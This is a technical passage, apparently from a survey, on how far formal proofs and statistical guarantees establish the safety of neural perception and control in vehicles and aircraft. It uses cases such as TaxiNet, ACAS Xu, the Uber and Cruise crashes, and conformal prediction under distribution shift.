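The earlier braking example relied on a data sheet that limited each sensor's error. Sayan Mitra and colleagues have developed a similar limit for camera systems, called a perception contract. For every true state x, the contract M gives a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, set out two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment covered, the perception system's estimate lies in M(x).
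- Correctness: if the controller receives any estimates that M allows, the vehicle meets its safety requirement.

If correctness and conformance both hold, and the contract covers every state the vehicle can reach, the vehicle meets its requirement. Researchers can prove correctness without analysing any images, because it depends only on the controller and the vehicle's motion. They usually have to test conformance rather than prove it.

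Li and colleagues applied this to a prototype landing system. A deep network called a U-Net finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns these into the aircraft's position and angles. This system is far too complex for neural network verifiers. The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 kilometres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres and must stay within a series of progressively smaller boxes.

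The researchers simulated 40,000 views with different ambient light and sun angles, and fitted a contract to the errors. When they could not prove that the aircraft would stay in the boxes, they removed the lighting conditions with the worst errors and tried again. After 12 rounds, the proof succeeded for the remaining conditions. The procedure had removed very dim and very bright light, as well as some nearly normal light in which glare from the sun hid the key points. In simulated landings, 8 out of 10 failed under the removed conditions, and all 30 succeeded under the remaining ones.

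Finding the glare problem was valuable, but the safety proof requires every estimate to satisfy the contract, and only 92.4 per cent of the samples did. Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to infer, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the true rate is at least 90 per cent. Strictly, the inequality requires the contract to be chosen before the samples are drawn, but with this many samples, choosing it afterwards probably makes little difference.

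In the 30 successful landings, 98.6 per cent of about 30,000 estimates conformed, leaving an average of around 14 violations per landing. So the theorem's condition generally failed, and the aircraft landed safely for reasons the theorem doesn't cover. Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent. The proof establishes how accurate the perception system would need to be, but doesn't show that this system meets that requirement.

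Later work makes contracts more flexible. Turnquist (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, calculates separate error bounds for different states. For example, large errors far from the runway need not loosen the bounds close to it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract in reverse. It works out which true states could have led to the current estimate, and the controller then acts on the riskiest one.

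A contract can still fail when the environment changes. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, found no earlier work on contracts that gives a guarantee once images come from a different distribution. They propose collecting data in the new environment, estimating the probability that the old model still describes it, and stating that probability alongside the guarantee.

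### Error tables for TaxiNet

In their analysis, engineers can also replace the camera and network with a table of how often the network makes each mistake. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed for an experimental system to keep aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, far larger than those Katz and colleagues could verify. Size doesn't matter for this method because researchers only have to run the network and count its errors.

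Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted TaxiNet's outputs into five positions and three headings, and compared them with the truth on 11,108 images from Boeing. The position was right 62 per cent of the time and the heading 70 per cent. This is the table for heading:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
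| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A program called PRISM combined these frequencies with simple models of the controller and aircraft to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline but pointing right. TaxiNet reads the position correctly with probability 0.842 and the heading as left with probability 0.107. If it does both, the controller turns the aircraft further right, which is a failure in the model. The probability of this happening in a single step is 0.842 × 0.107, or about 9 per cent. Another combination of errors adds about half a percentage point to the probability of failure.

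The calculation is exact for the model, but it assumes that the 11,108 images represent those the aircraft will encounter and that the distribution never changes. It also assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. If a shadow across the taxiway causes a misreading, the shadow will probably still be there in the next frame. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by making separate tables for bright and dark images, since a single pooled table allows the light to change from day to night between frames.

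Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but this was so slow that they got no further than four steps in two hours, whereas PRISM handled 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. The method is the only one here that yields a probability of failure for a network of realistic size, which a safety claim needs, but how far that probability can be trusted depends on the sample of images used to estimate it.

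### Three failures on the road

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

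Whenever the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not detect that she was crossing. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver looking at a phone instead of watching the road, and it also criticised Uber's safety management.

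A perturbation certificate would not have ruled out this crash, even though the changing labels look like a lack of robustness. Successive sensor readings of a moving scene differ by far more than a typical ε. A network that steadily called Herzberg a vehicle would also have passed a robustness check. No certificate for the classifier would have removed the braking delay or made the driver look up. A proof about the whole car might have exposed the problem, but only if its model included people crossing in the middle of the road, which the designers had left out.

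On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. In its recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and that it was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that her legs were in view of a side camera but that the software did not classify or track them.

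Here the car's estimate of the woman's position was wrong. A perturbation certificate would not have ruled that out, since it could at most have shown that the error persisted under small changes to the image. A perception contract is more relevant because it limits the error in the estimated position. But for it to help, engineers would have had to include a person lying under the car among the states they tested, and if they had thought of that, they could also have programmed the car to stay still.

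In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after one of its driverless cars in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo said that the lights and the stop sign were not visible from where its car approached. That December, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses.

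If the lights were out of view, the camera images didn't contain the information the car needed, and a guarantee that small changes to those images make no difference would not have supplied it. When the lights are visible, a certificate could help show that the network keeps recognising them, but the car must also stay stopped until they stop flashing. No property of a single image can express that requirement, because it concerns how the car moves over time.

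## Control: from a property of the network to the safety of the vehicle

Specifications are clearest in control, where a network steers a vehicle using a few measurements such as positions and speeds. Engineers can define the hazard exactly, for example as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart, and can describe the vehicle's motion with equations. Control is therefore the best place to test the composition premise, which is that if the network has the property proved for it, the whole system avoids the hazard.

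### Following every possible path

The network and the vehicle it steers form a closed loop, because each command changes the next measurements. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe it with a rule for getting from one state to the next:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + δ · (F(xₜ) + B·u(xₜ) + ε).

Here x is the list of numbers describing the vehicle's state, u is the network's command, F and B describe the physics, ε is a bounded disturbance such as wind, and δ is the length of a time step. The system is safe if the vehicle reaches its goal and never enters an unsafe state, for every starting state and disturbance within the allowed ranges.

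Nobody can try every starting state, so reachability analysis follows sets of states. The verifier begins with the set of all starting states and bounds the commands the network could give from them. It then uses the equations of motion to find a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in one step later, and repeats the process from that set. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the vehicle in the model is safe for the period the analysis covers.

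Suppose a car is x metres from the middle of its lane. At each step, the network moves the car sideways by −x/2, and wind pushes it by up to 0.1 m. The car starts within 1 m of the middle and must stay within 2 m. Its next position is x/2 plus the wind, so it is within 0.6 m of the middle after one step and within 0.4 m after two.

A verifier that treats the network and the physics separately gets a much looser bound on the car's position. It keeps the ranges of x (−1 to 1) and the command (−0.5 to 0.5), but discards the fact that the command always points back towards the middle. Adding the ranges gives 1.6 m after one step and 2.5 m after two, so the proof fails even though the car is safe. Interval bounds lose information in the same way inside a network, but here the loss also grows with every time step.

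According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early closed-loop methods often had large errors of this type. Akinwande and colleagues reduce these errors by combining the network and the physics at all time steps into one calculation and applying branch-and-bound to both. They report significant improvements over earlier tools but still call scalability the central obstacle, because the best tools cannot yet handle the networks and physics of real applications.

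### Near-collisions with ACAS Xu

The designers of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a large table. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space. The system chooses a network based on its previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine possible values).

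In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of individual networks, such as the property described earlier about an intruder directly ahead. Each proof covers a single decision, but in an actual encounter the system makes a new decision every second, and each turn changes the inputs to the next decision.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop assuming perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows all advice exactly and immediately. A real system would also have to cope with noise, delays and intruders that turn.

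They worked backwards from the near-collisions, which they divided into 1.27 million small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to check whether the networks would have given the advice that leads into that set. They repeated this until no earlier state was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where the system is inactive. Rounding positions, speeds and angles kept the number of states finite, so they only had to run the networks, which is possible for networks of any size. When they found a path to a near-collision, they replayed it with the original networks and no rounding.

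The search usually took less than a minute to find a near-collision that the original networks also produced. In one case, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

In a more worrying case, a tail chase, the intruder came from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the slower aircraft flew at 114 feet per second and was already moving away from the intruder's path. The system advised a right turn and kept the slower aircraft turning for 54 seconds, through nearly 90 degrees, which brought it back into the intruder's path. The two aircraft ended up 254 feet apart. The positions and speeds in Bak and Tran's record imply that they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if the slower one had flown straight.

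The proved property about intruders ahead holds throughout this encounter because the intruder is never ahead. Proving many such properties would have ruled out the near-collision only if someone had also proved that together they keep the aircraft apart.

Random simulation rarely finds these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at the same altitude and another 150 million in which the altitude difference was shrinking. They found about 1,700 near-collisions in the first group and about seven in the second. The simulations gave every speed and angle in the range equal weight, so these figures are not accident rates.

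| Encounters | Fastest own aircraft in a simulated near-collision | Fastest found by working backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Altitude difference shrinking | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Someone relying on the simulations could have concluded that aircraft flying faster than 500 feet per second were safe, which is false.

Bak and Tran did prove safety when the aircraft carrying the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and checked 3.7 million cases. Its scope is narrow because 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner and far faster than most unmanned aircraft. It also applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs, so engineers relying on it would have to add the same rounding to the aircraft's software.

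The analysis also checks for near-collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

### The embedding gap

Converting an encounter into numbers for the network can cause a failure even when every measurement is exact. ACAS Xu describes the direction to the intruder as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so an intruder directly behind can have either value. In one of Bak and Tran's near-collisions, the intruder crossed this line a few seconds before the end. The angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the near-collision. A robustness proof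 for the network would not have ruled out this failure, because the two angles are numerically far apart even though they describe the same direction.

To bridge what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, divide the proof of a system's safety into three statements:

1. The system is safe with any controller that meets a certain condition, stated in physical units.
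2. Any network with a certain mathematical property meets that condition once the conversions are included.
3. The trained network has that property.

Proof assistants, which help people write and check general proofs, suit the first statement, and neural network verifiers suit the third. Neither handles the second well. In the language Vehicle, engineers write the condition once, in units such as metres, and the compiler translates it for training, for the verifier and for the proof assistant Agda.

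Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it on a car in a cross-wind on a road 6 m wide. Let p be the car's previous distance from the middle of the road and p′ its current distance. The sensor readings s and s′ of these distances are each off by at most 0.25 m, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 m per time step in each step. The network receives both readings and outputs a change c in the car's sideways speed. The condition is that

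|c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

whenever both readings are within 3.25 m of the middle.

This condition is just enough to keep the car on the road. In the last step the car moved by p′ − p, so its next position is p′ + (p′ − p) + c, plus the change in the wind. The condition makes c equal to −2s′ + s, give or take 1.25. The positions then cancel out, leaving only the errors: less than 1.25 m from the network, up to 1 m from the wind, and up to 0.5 m and 0.25 m from the two sensor readings. These add up to less than 3 m, which is half the width of the road. The next reading must then be within 3.25 m, so the same argument applies to every later step.

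The network receives readings rescaled so that −4 m becomes 0 and 4 m becomes 1. If an engineer changed this scaling but not the property given to the verifier, the proof about the network would still be valid but would no longer show that the car stays on the road. Vehicle prevents this kind of mistake, but it can't correct the model of the car, which unrealistically allows the sideways speed to change instantly by any amount.

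### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

The cross-wind proof has no time limit because it identifies a set of states the car can never leave. A barrier certificate generalises this idea. It is a function that is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, with a proof that the vehicle can never move from a state where the function is at most zero to one where it is positive. For the car in the lane, |x| − 1 works because a car within 1 m of the middle is always within 0.6 m one step later.

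A Lyapunov certificate shows that the vehicle settles at a target. It uses a function V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and that decreases with every step. Without wind, the car in the lane halves its distance from the middle at each step, so V = x² falls to a quarter of its value. With wind, V is certain to decrease only when the car is more than 0.2 m from the middle, so the proof shows only that the car ends up about that close. The states from which a vehicle settles at its target form its region of attraction.

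These certificates let a verifier check a single step instead of the system's whole future, which is much easier. Researchers often train a second neural network to serve as V. Training can enforce the conditions only at sampled states, so a verifier must then check the whole region between them, as *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes. If a solver finds a state that violates the conditions, researchers can use it to refine the certificate. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also discusses this approach.

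The 2026 verification competition included a Lyapunov benchmark for a small drone. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them in two dimensions, so the verifiers did not have to handle sines and cosines. The results therefore apply to an approximation of a simplified drone. Applying them to a real one would require bounds on both the network's approximation error and the error introduced by simplifying the drone.

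A controller may also be stable over a larger region than anyone has proved. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a verified controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. Numerical calculations indicated that its region of attraction was larger than the certified region, so failing to certify a state is only weak evidence that it is dangerous.

### Envelopes of safe actions

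People have already proved general control strategies safe for some vehicles, and such a proof also covers any neural network shown to follow the strategy. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a control envelope, a rule for which actions are allowed in each state. People can use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to prove that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for an unlimited time. A verifier then only has to prove that the network stays within the envelope.

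Teuber and colleagues use the running example of a car that follows another on a straight road. If the car is closing the gap at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², the gap shrinks by 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m before the car stops closing it. If the controller makes one decision per second and keeps the current speed, the gap shrinks by another 10 m before the car can brake. An envelope can therefore always allow full braking, but allow the car to keep its speed only if the gap is more than 20 m. This works for a trip of any length, whereas they note that reachability proofs often cover only seconds. But in the model, the car in front drives at constant speed, so the theorem doesn't apply if that car brakes.

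Teuber and colleagues also tested eight networks from a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Each network is used after a particular previous piece of advice. For intruders in level flight, they proved that the two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe. The other six were unsafe, and the tool listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples for each. In one example, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at the same rate. A near-collision follows six seconds later.

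Even the two positive results are limited. The analysis leaves out "clear of conflict", so it doesn't show that the networks give a warning whenever the pilot needs one. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

Their method is still useful for finding weaknesses that tests miss. They trained a network to steer an airship in wind, and it performed very well on average, but the analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. The largest networks they verified had 270 neurons, which is enough for some collision-avoidance systems but far too few for processing camera images.

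### Verified controllers on a real racing car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, checked whether closed-loop proofs predict how a real vehicle behaves. They used a small racing car that steers through hallways using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. A full scan has 1,081 beams, but the verifier could not handle that many, so most of the controllers used only 21.

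The researchers trained 12 of these 21-beam controllers, half with a learning algorithm called DDPG and half with a newer one called TD3. They then tried to prove that each would keep the car at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one corner. They proved this for seven controllers. Four proofs did not finish, and the verifier crashed on the remaining controller.

They then drove the car ten times with each controller in a real hallway of the same dimensions. Shiny surfaces can deflect a laser beam so that the sensor reports open space where there is a wall. The researchers therefore did one set of runs with most of these surfaces covered and another with the hallway unchanged.

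| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 verified, DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 5 verified, TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 4 unverified, DDPG | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 1 unverified, TD3 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The two verified DDPG controllers each had nine safe runs out of ten with the surfaces covered. In the unchanged hallway, one had no safe runs and the other had two. The five verified TD3 controllers each had nine safe runs in the unchanged hallway, but so did the unverified one.

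When the surfaces were covered, the verified controllers were safe in 91 per cent of runs and the unverified ones in 90 per cent. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a proof made a controller safer, although Ivanov and colleagues write that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in those runs. In the unchanged hallway, the learning algorithm was a much better predictor of safety than verification. TD3 controllers were safe in 90 per cent of runs there and DDPG controllers in 37 per cent.

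These proofs already linked the network to the car's motion, but the failures occurred because the model of the sensor was wrong. When the researchers removed five beams near the corner, the simulated car crashed in much the same way as the real one. They tried to train a controller that could cope with missing beams, but did not succeed.

In 2023, Waite and colleagues added these faults to the model. They used recordings from the real car to train a network that predicts which beams will be lost. They also trained a denoiser, which reconstructs what the scan should have looked like. They then proved that one controller, combined with the denoiser, would take the corner safely despite the predicted faults. The proof divided the starting conditions into 8,236 pieces, which took about three hours each on average.

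The fault model correctly predicted the complete pattern of lost beams in 87 per cent of scans, but the researchers measured this on the same 115 recordings they used for training. On some real scans, the controller's steering differed by the full 30-degree range from its steering on the modelled scan. The simulated crash rates were broadly similar to the real ones, though a controller that crashed in all ten real runs completed 29 per cent of its simulated runs without crashing.

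Waite and colleagues did not test the new system on the car, and the controller they chose had already completed nine of its ten runs in the unchanged hallway. The new proof addresses the right problem, but nobody has shown that it makes the car safer.

### Fallback controllers

Engineers can also use a network they cannot verify if a monitor checks each action before the vehicle carries it out and replaces any unsafe action with one from a simpler fallback controller. In the cruise-control example above, the network might output a command to hold speed when the gap is 15 m. The monitor would reject this because the rule requires more than 20 m, and the fallback controller would brake instead, which takes 10 m. The safety proof then depends on the monitor, the fallback and the physics, so the network can be any size.

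The fallback has to take over while a safe action still exists. At a gap of 8 m, even full braking is too late, so the proof must show that the monitor never lets the car get into that situation.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) combines this approach with verification of a small network. A large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a safety module with two layers of 32 neurons. The module uses these numbers and distance readings from a LiDAR to choose the robot's action. Safety rules forbid certain actions when the readings fall in a dangerous range. The verifier looks for readings at which the module obeys these rules whatever numbers the large model supplies, so that at those readings a misunderstanding by the large model can't lead to a forbidden action. Wherever the verifier can't certify the module,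 a monitor replaces any forbidden action.

The researchers tested this on a wheeled robot in a real room, with 77.1 per cent of the module's input range certified. The robot never collided in 18 runs with the monitor, but collided in five of 18 without it. It reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of runs either way. In simulation, the monitor also eliminated violations, but it reduced one version's success rate from 80.1 to 68.2 per cent.

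The difference in collisions is unlikely to be luck, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15 per cent. The certificate is also probabilistic. The verifier was set to target 97.6 per cent confidence that the module breaks the rules in at most 0.5 per cent of the certified region. The 0.5 per cent is a share of the region's volume, and a robot might spend much more than 0.5 per cent of its time in the faulty part.

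The rules also apply to one action at a time, and Corsi and colleagues did not prove that obeying them prevents every collision. The monitor relies on the same LiDAR as the network, so if a shiny surface made a wall look like open space, as in the racing-car experiment, both would receive the wrong distances. A fallback protects well against a network's bad decisions, but it needs an independent sensor to protect against bad measurements.

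### Which safety claims the proofs support

A proof about a network alone supports a claim about its individual decisions. ACAS Xu shows that such a proof can fall well short of establishing collision avoidance, even when experts wrote the properties and the conditions are ideal. To claim that a vehicle avoids a hazard, engineers need a closed-loop proof or an envelope proof. The claim should include the starting states, the time limit and the assumed behaviour of other vehicles.

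Such a proof supports a claim about a real vehicle when engineers can check whether its assumptions hold. The cross-wind proof is a good example because it assumes a maximum sensor error and a maximum change in wind speed, both of which engineers could test on a road. They would also have to show that the car can steer as quickly as the model assumes. The original racing-car proof assumed that every laser beam returned the correct distance, which was false in the hallway where the car had to drive.

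Negative results need less additional evidence. If the networks steer two aircraft toward each other even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the designers have good reason to change the system before anyone flies with it. The added accident risk depends on how often aircraft meet in that way, which neither a proof nor a counterexample can establish.

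## Operating conditions and rare events

A theorem about a network or vehicle applies only while its conditions hold. How far engineers can rely on a condition depends on whether the system enforces it, checks it while running, or assumes it.

### Enforced, checked and assumed conditions

An enforced condition holds because the design prevents violations. If a braking proof covers speeds up to 50 km/h, a speed limiter can keep the car within that range. But a limiter that only cuts engine power won't hold the car back on a steep downhill.

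A system that checks a condition can detect when the condition fails and respond. For example, a car with two distance sensors can slow down whenever their readings differ by more than a metre. There is no such protection when a condition is only assumed, and the most common assumption is that future inputs will resemble past ones.

The wheeled robot built by Corsi and colleagues has conditions of all three types. The proof about its small safety module requires every number from the large model to lie between −1 and 1. The large model's last step is tanh, whose output always lies in that range, so this condition holds however wrong the output is for a given image. The certificate covers only part of the module's input range, so the robot checks at each step whether the current input is in that part. The third condition is an assumption that the LiDAR reports true distances.

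Engineers can often check an assumption instead of relying on it, but the check usually depends on a new assumption. Suppose two distance sensors are compared to catch errors, and each is wrong in one hour out of 10,000. If their faults are independent, both are wrong in one hour out of 100 million. But if heavy rain gives both the same wrong reading in one hour out of a million, this shared fault is a hundred times as common as two independent faults coinciding, and comparing the sensors won't detect it because their readings agree.

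### What statistical guarantees assume

When engineers can neither enforce nor check a condition, they usually rely on statistics. Sampling bounds such as Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for certified accuracy, assume that the samples are independent and come from the same source as future inputs.

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to each prediction. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car in front. Engineers collect 999 frames that they did not use in training, measure the true distances and sort the network's errors by size. If the 950th smallest error is 2 m, the system reports every new estimate with a margin of plus or minus 2 m.

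The guarantee requires the new frame to be exchangeable with the other 999, which means every ordering of the 1,000 frames is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The interval contains the true distance if the new error is among the 950 smallest, which has a probability of at least 95 per cent. This probability is called the coverage.

The 95 per cent coverage guarantee holds for any network, since a poor one just gets wide intervals. But the 95 per cent is an average over new frames and possible sets of calibration frames, not the probability that the interval contains the true value for a particular frame at night in the rain.

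Exchangeability is easy to lose by accident. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted how long simulated jet engines would last. When they calibrated 95 per cent intervals on engines outside the training data, the intervals covered 96 per cent of cases from new engines. When they calibrated on random readings from engines that also appeared in the training data, coverage fell to 90 per cent overall and 78 per cent in the worst group. The model's errors were smaller on engines in its training data than on new ones, so the intervals were too narrow. The same problem could arise for a car if frames from a single drive were used for both training and calibration.

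### A rare group behind a good average

Suppose the distance system processes 1,000 new frames, with these results:

| Frames | Number | Interval contains the true distance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 960 | 936 | 97.5% |
| Night | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The system delivers exactly the coverage it promised, but somebody who drives only at night gets 35 per cent.

The average also depends on the mix of frames. If winter raises the share of night frames to 30 per cent, overall coverage drops to about 79 per cent, even though the network performs just as well on each kind of frame. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested an image classifier on 100 different mixes of 26 groups of images. Standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target on some mixes. A version calibrated for the worst case met the target on every mix,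 but its coverage was far higher than necessary, which generally means less precise answers.

Engineers can calibrate separately for groups such as day and night, but they have to identify each group in advance and have enough examples of it. The method needs at least 19 calibration frames from a group to give a finite 95 per cent interval for that group.

### Coverage after conditions change

Lawal and colleagues mainly studied distribution shift, in which a system's inputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers, differ from those in its training data. They tested 12 methods of producing 95 per cent intervals on seven engineering datasets, five times each. They trained each method on data from one range of conditions, then tested it on both similar data and data from outside that range, such as concrete older than any in the training set.

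On data similar to the training data, the conformal methods' intervals contained the true value in at least 94.6 per cent of cases in every dataset. Outside the training range, average coverage was between 40 and 75 per cent for the 11 methods that always give an interval. In one test, the methods were trained to predict the heating needs of buildings with glazing of up to 25 per cent and then tested on buildings with 40 per cent. Methods based on decision trees repeated what they had learned at 25 per cent, and their intervals contained the true value in only 2 to 4 per cent of cases.

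The twelfth method gives no answer when new inputs look too different from the calibration data. It gave no answer in 85 per cent of the cases outside the training range, which is sensible if something else can take over. It answered only 3 per cent of the concrete cases, and its intervals contained the true value in 67 per cent of those.

A shift can also leave the inputs looking normal. One dataset came from an air-quality sensor in an Italian city, and the methods trained on readings taken before December. No input had more than 1.6 per cent of its later readings outside the earlier range. But cold weather and ageing had changed the relation between the sensor's readings and the true level of carbon monoxide, and one method's coverage stayed between 69 and 74 per cent from December to March. Detecting such a change requires comparing predictions with some true values.

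Moving from simulated to real images can be worse. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained networks on synthetic images to estimate a spacecraft's orientation and calibrated them to 90 per cent coverage on additional synthetic images. On real photographs of a model spacecraft, coverage was 21 to 38 per cent in diffuse light and 9 to 15 per cent under a harsh lamp. The distances to the spacecraft matched those in the simulator, so the difference lay in how the images looked. The braking and landing proofs described earlier also relied on simulated images.

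These tests show that good coverage on old data is little evidence of good coverage in new conditions. They don't show how much coverage a typical system loses in use, because the shifts were deliberately severe. The same applies to vehicles that plan their routes using conformal predictions of where pedestrians will go. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that the safety guarantees of such planners hold only when the deployment and training environments match.

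### How much testing a rare failure needs

Engineers could instead run the whole system and wait for failures. Suppose it fails with probability p in each hour, independently of other hours. The probability of n hours without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

Testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p per hour if a system with rate p would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. At that rate, the chance of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−pn), which falls to 0.05 when pn = ln 20, or about 3. The test therefore needs about 3/p hours without a failure.

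| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Vehicles in a fleet can pool their driving hours. The imaginary fleet from earlier, which drives ten million hours a year, would need three years without a failure to support its target of 10⁻⁷, but 300 years to support 10⁻⁹. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p hours. If the engineers retrain the network, the hours they have already collected are evidence about a different system.

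A common requirement for civil aircraft is at most 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The requirement is therefore reasonable, even though testing can't show that a system meets it.

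In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered two ways to avoid such long tests. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

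The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour and the failures are independent, two versions fail together roughly 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. But if the true joint rate is 10⁻⁷, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Independence is also doubtful. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. The same is probably true of neural networks, since a pedestrian in fog is hard for any camera system to detect.

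Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance of another t hours without a failure is 50 per cent, so a thousand hours without a failure justify only even odds of a thousand more. To be much more confident than this, the observer must have good reason to trust the system before the test begins.

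### What a proof adds

A proof can supply such a reason because it doesn't depend on sampling. The cross-wind proof described earlier covers every pair of readings in its range, including pairs that might occur once in a billion hours of driving, so engineers don't have to find those pairs through testing. But Littlewood and Strigini warn, as Smith did, that a proof can't show that its description of the environment matches reality, so engineers still need evidence that its conditions hold.

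Suppose the target is 10⁻⁹ harms per hour, the proof rules out harm while its conditions hold, and one in 100 violations of those conditions leads to harm. Violations may then occur at a rate of up to 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing that they are rarer than this takes 30 million hours without a violation, or about 3,400 years for one car. Without the proof and a good fallback, testing would take 3 billion hours without harm. The engineers must also show that at most one violation in 100 leads to harm, which takes about 300 staged violations without harm.

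Some conditions are easier to test than a whole vehicle. A manufacturer could run 1,000 distance sensors on a bench and collect 30 million hours of data in less than three and a half years. But the bench would have to reproduce the rain, dirt and shiny surfaces that make sensors fail on the road.

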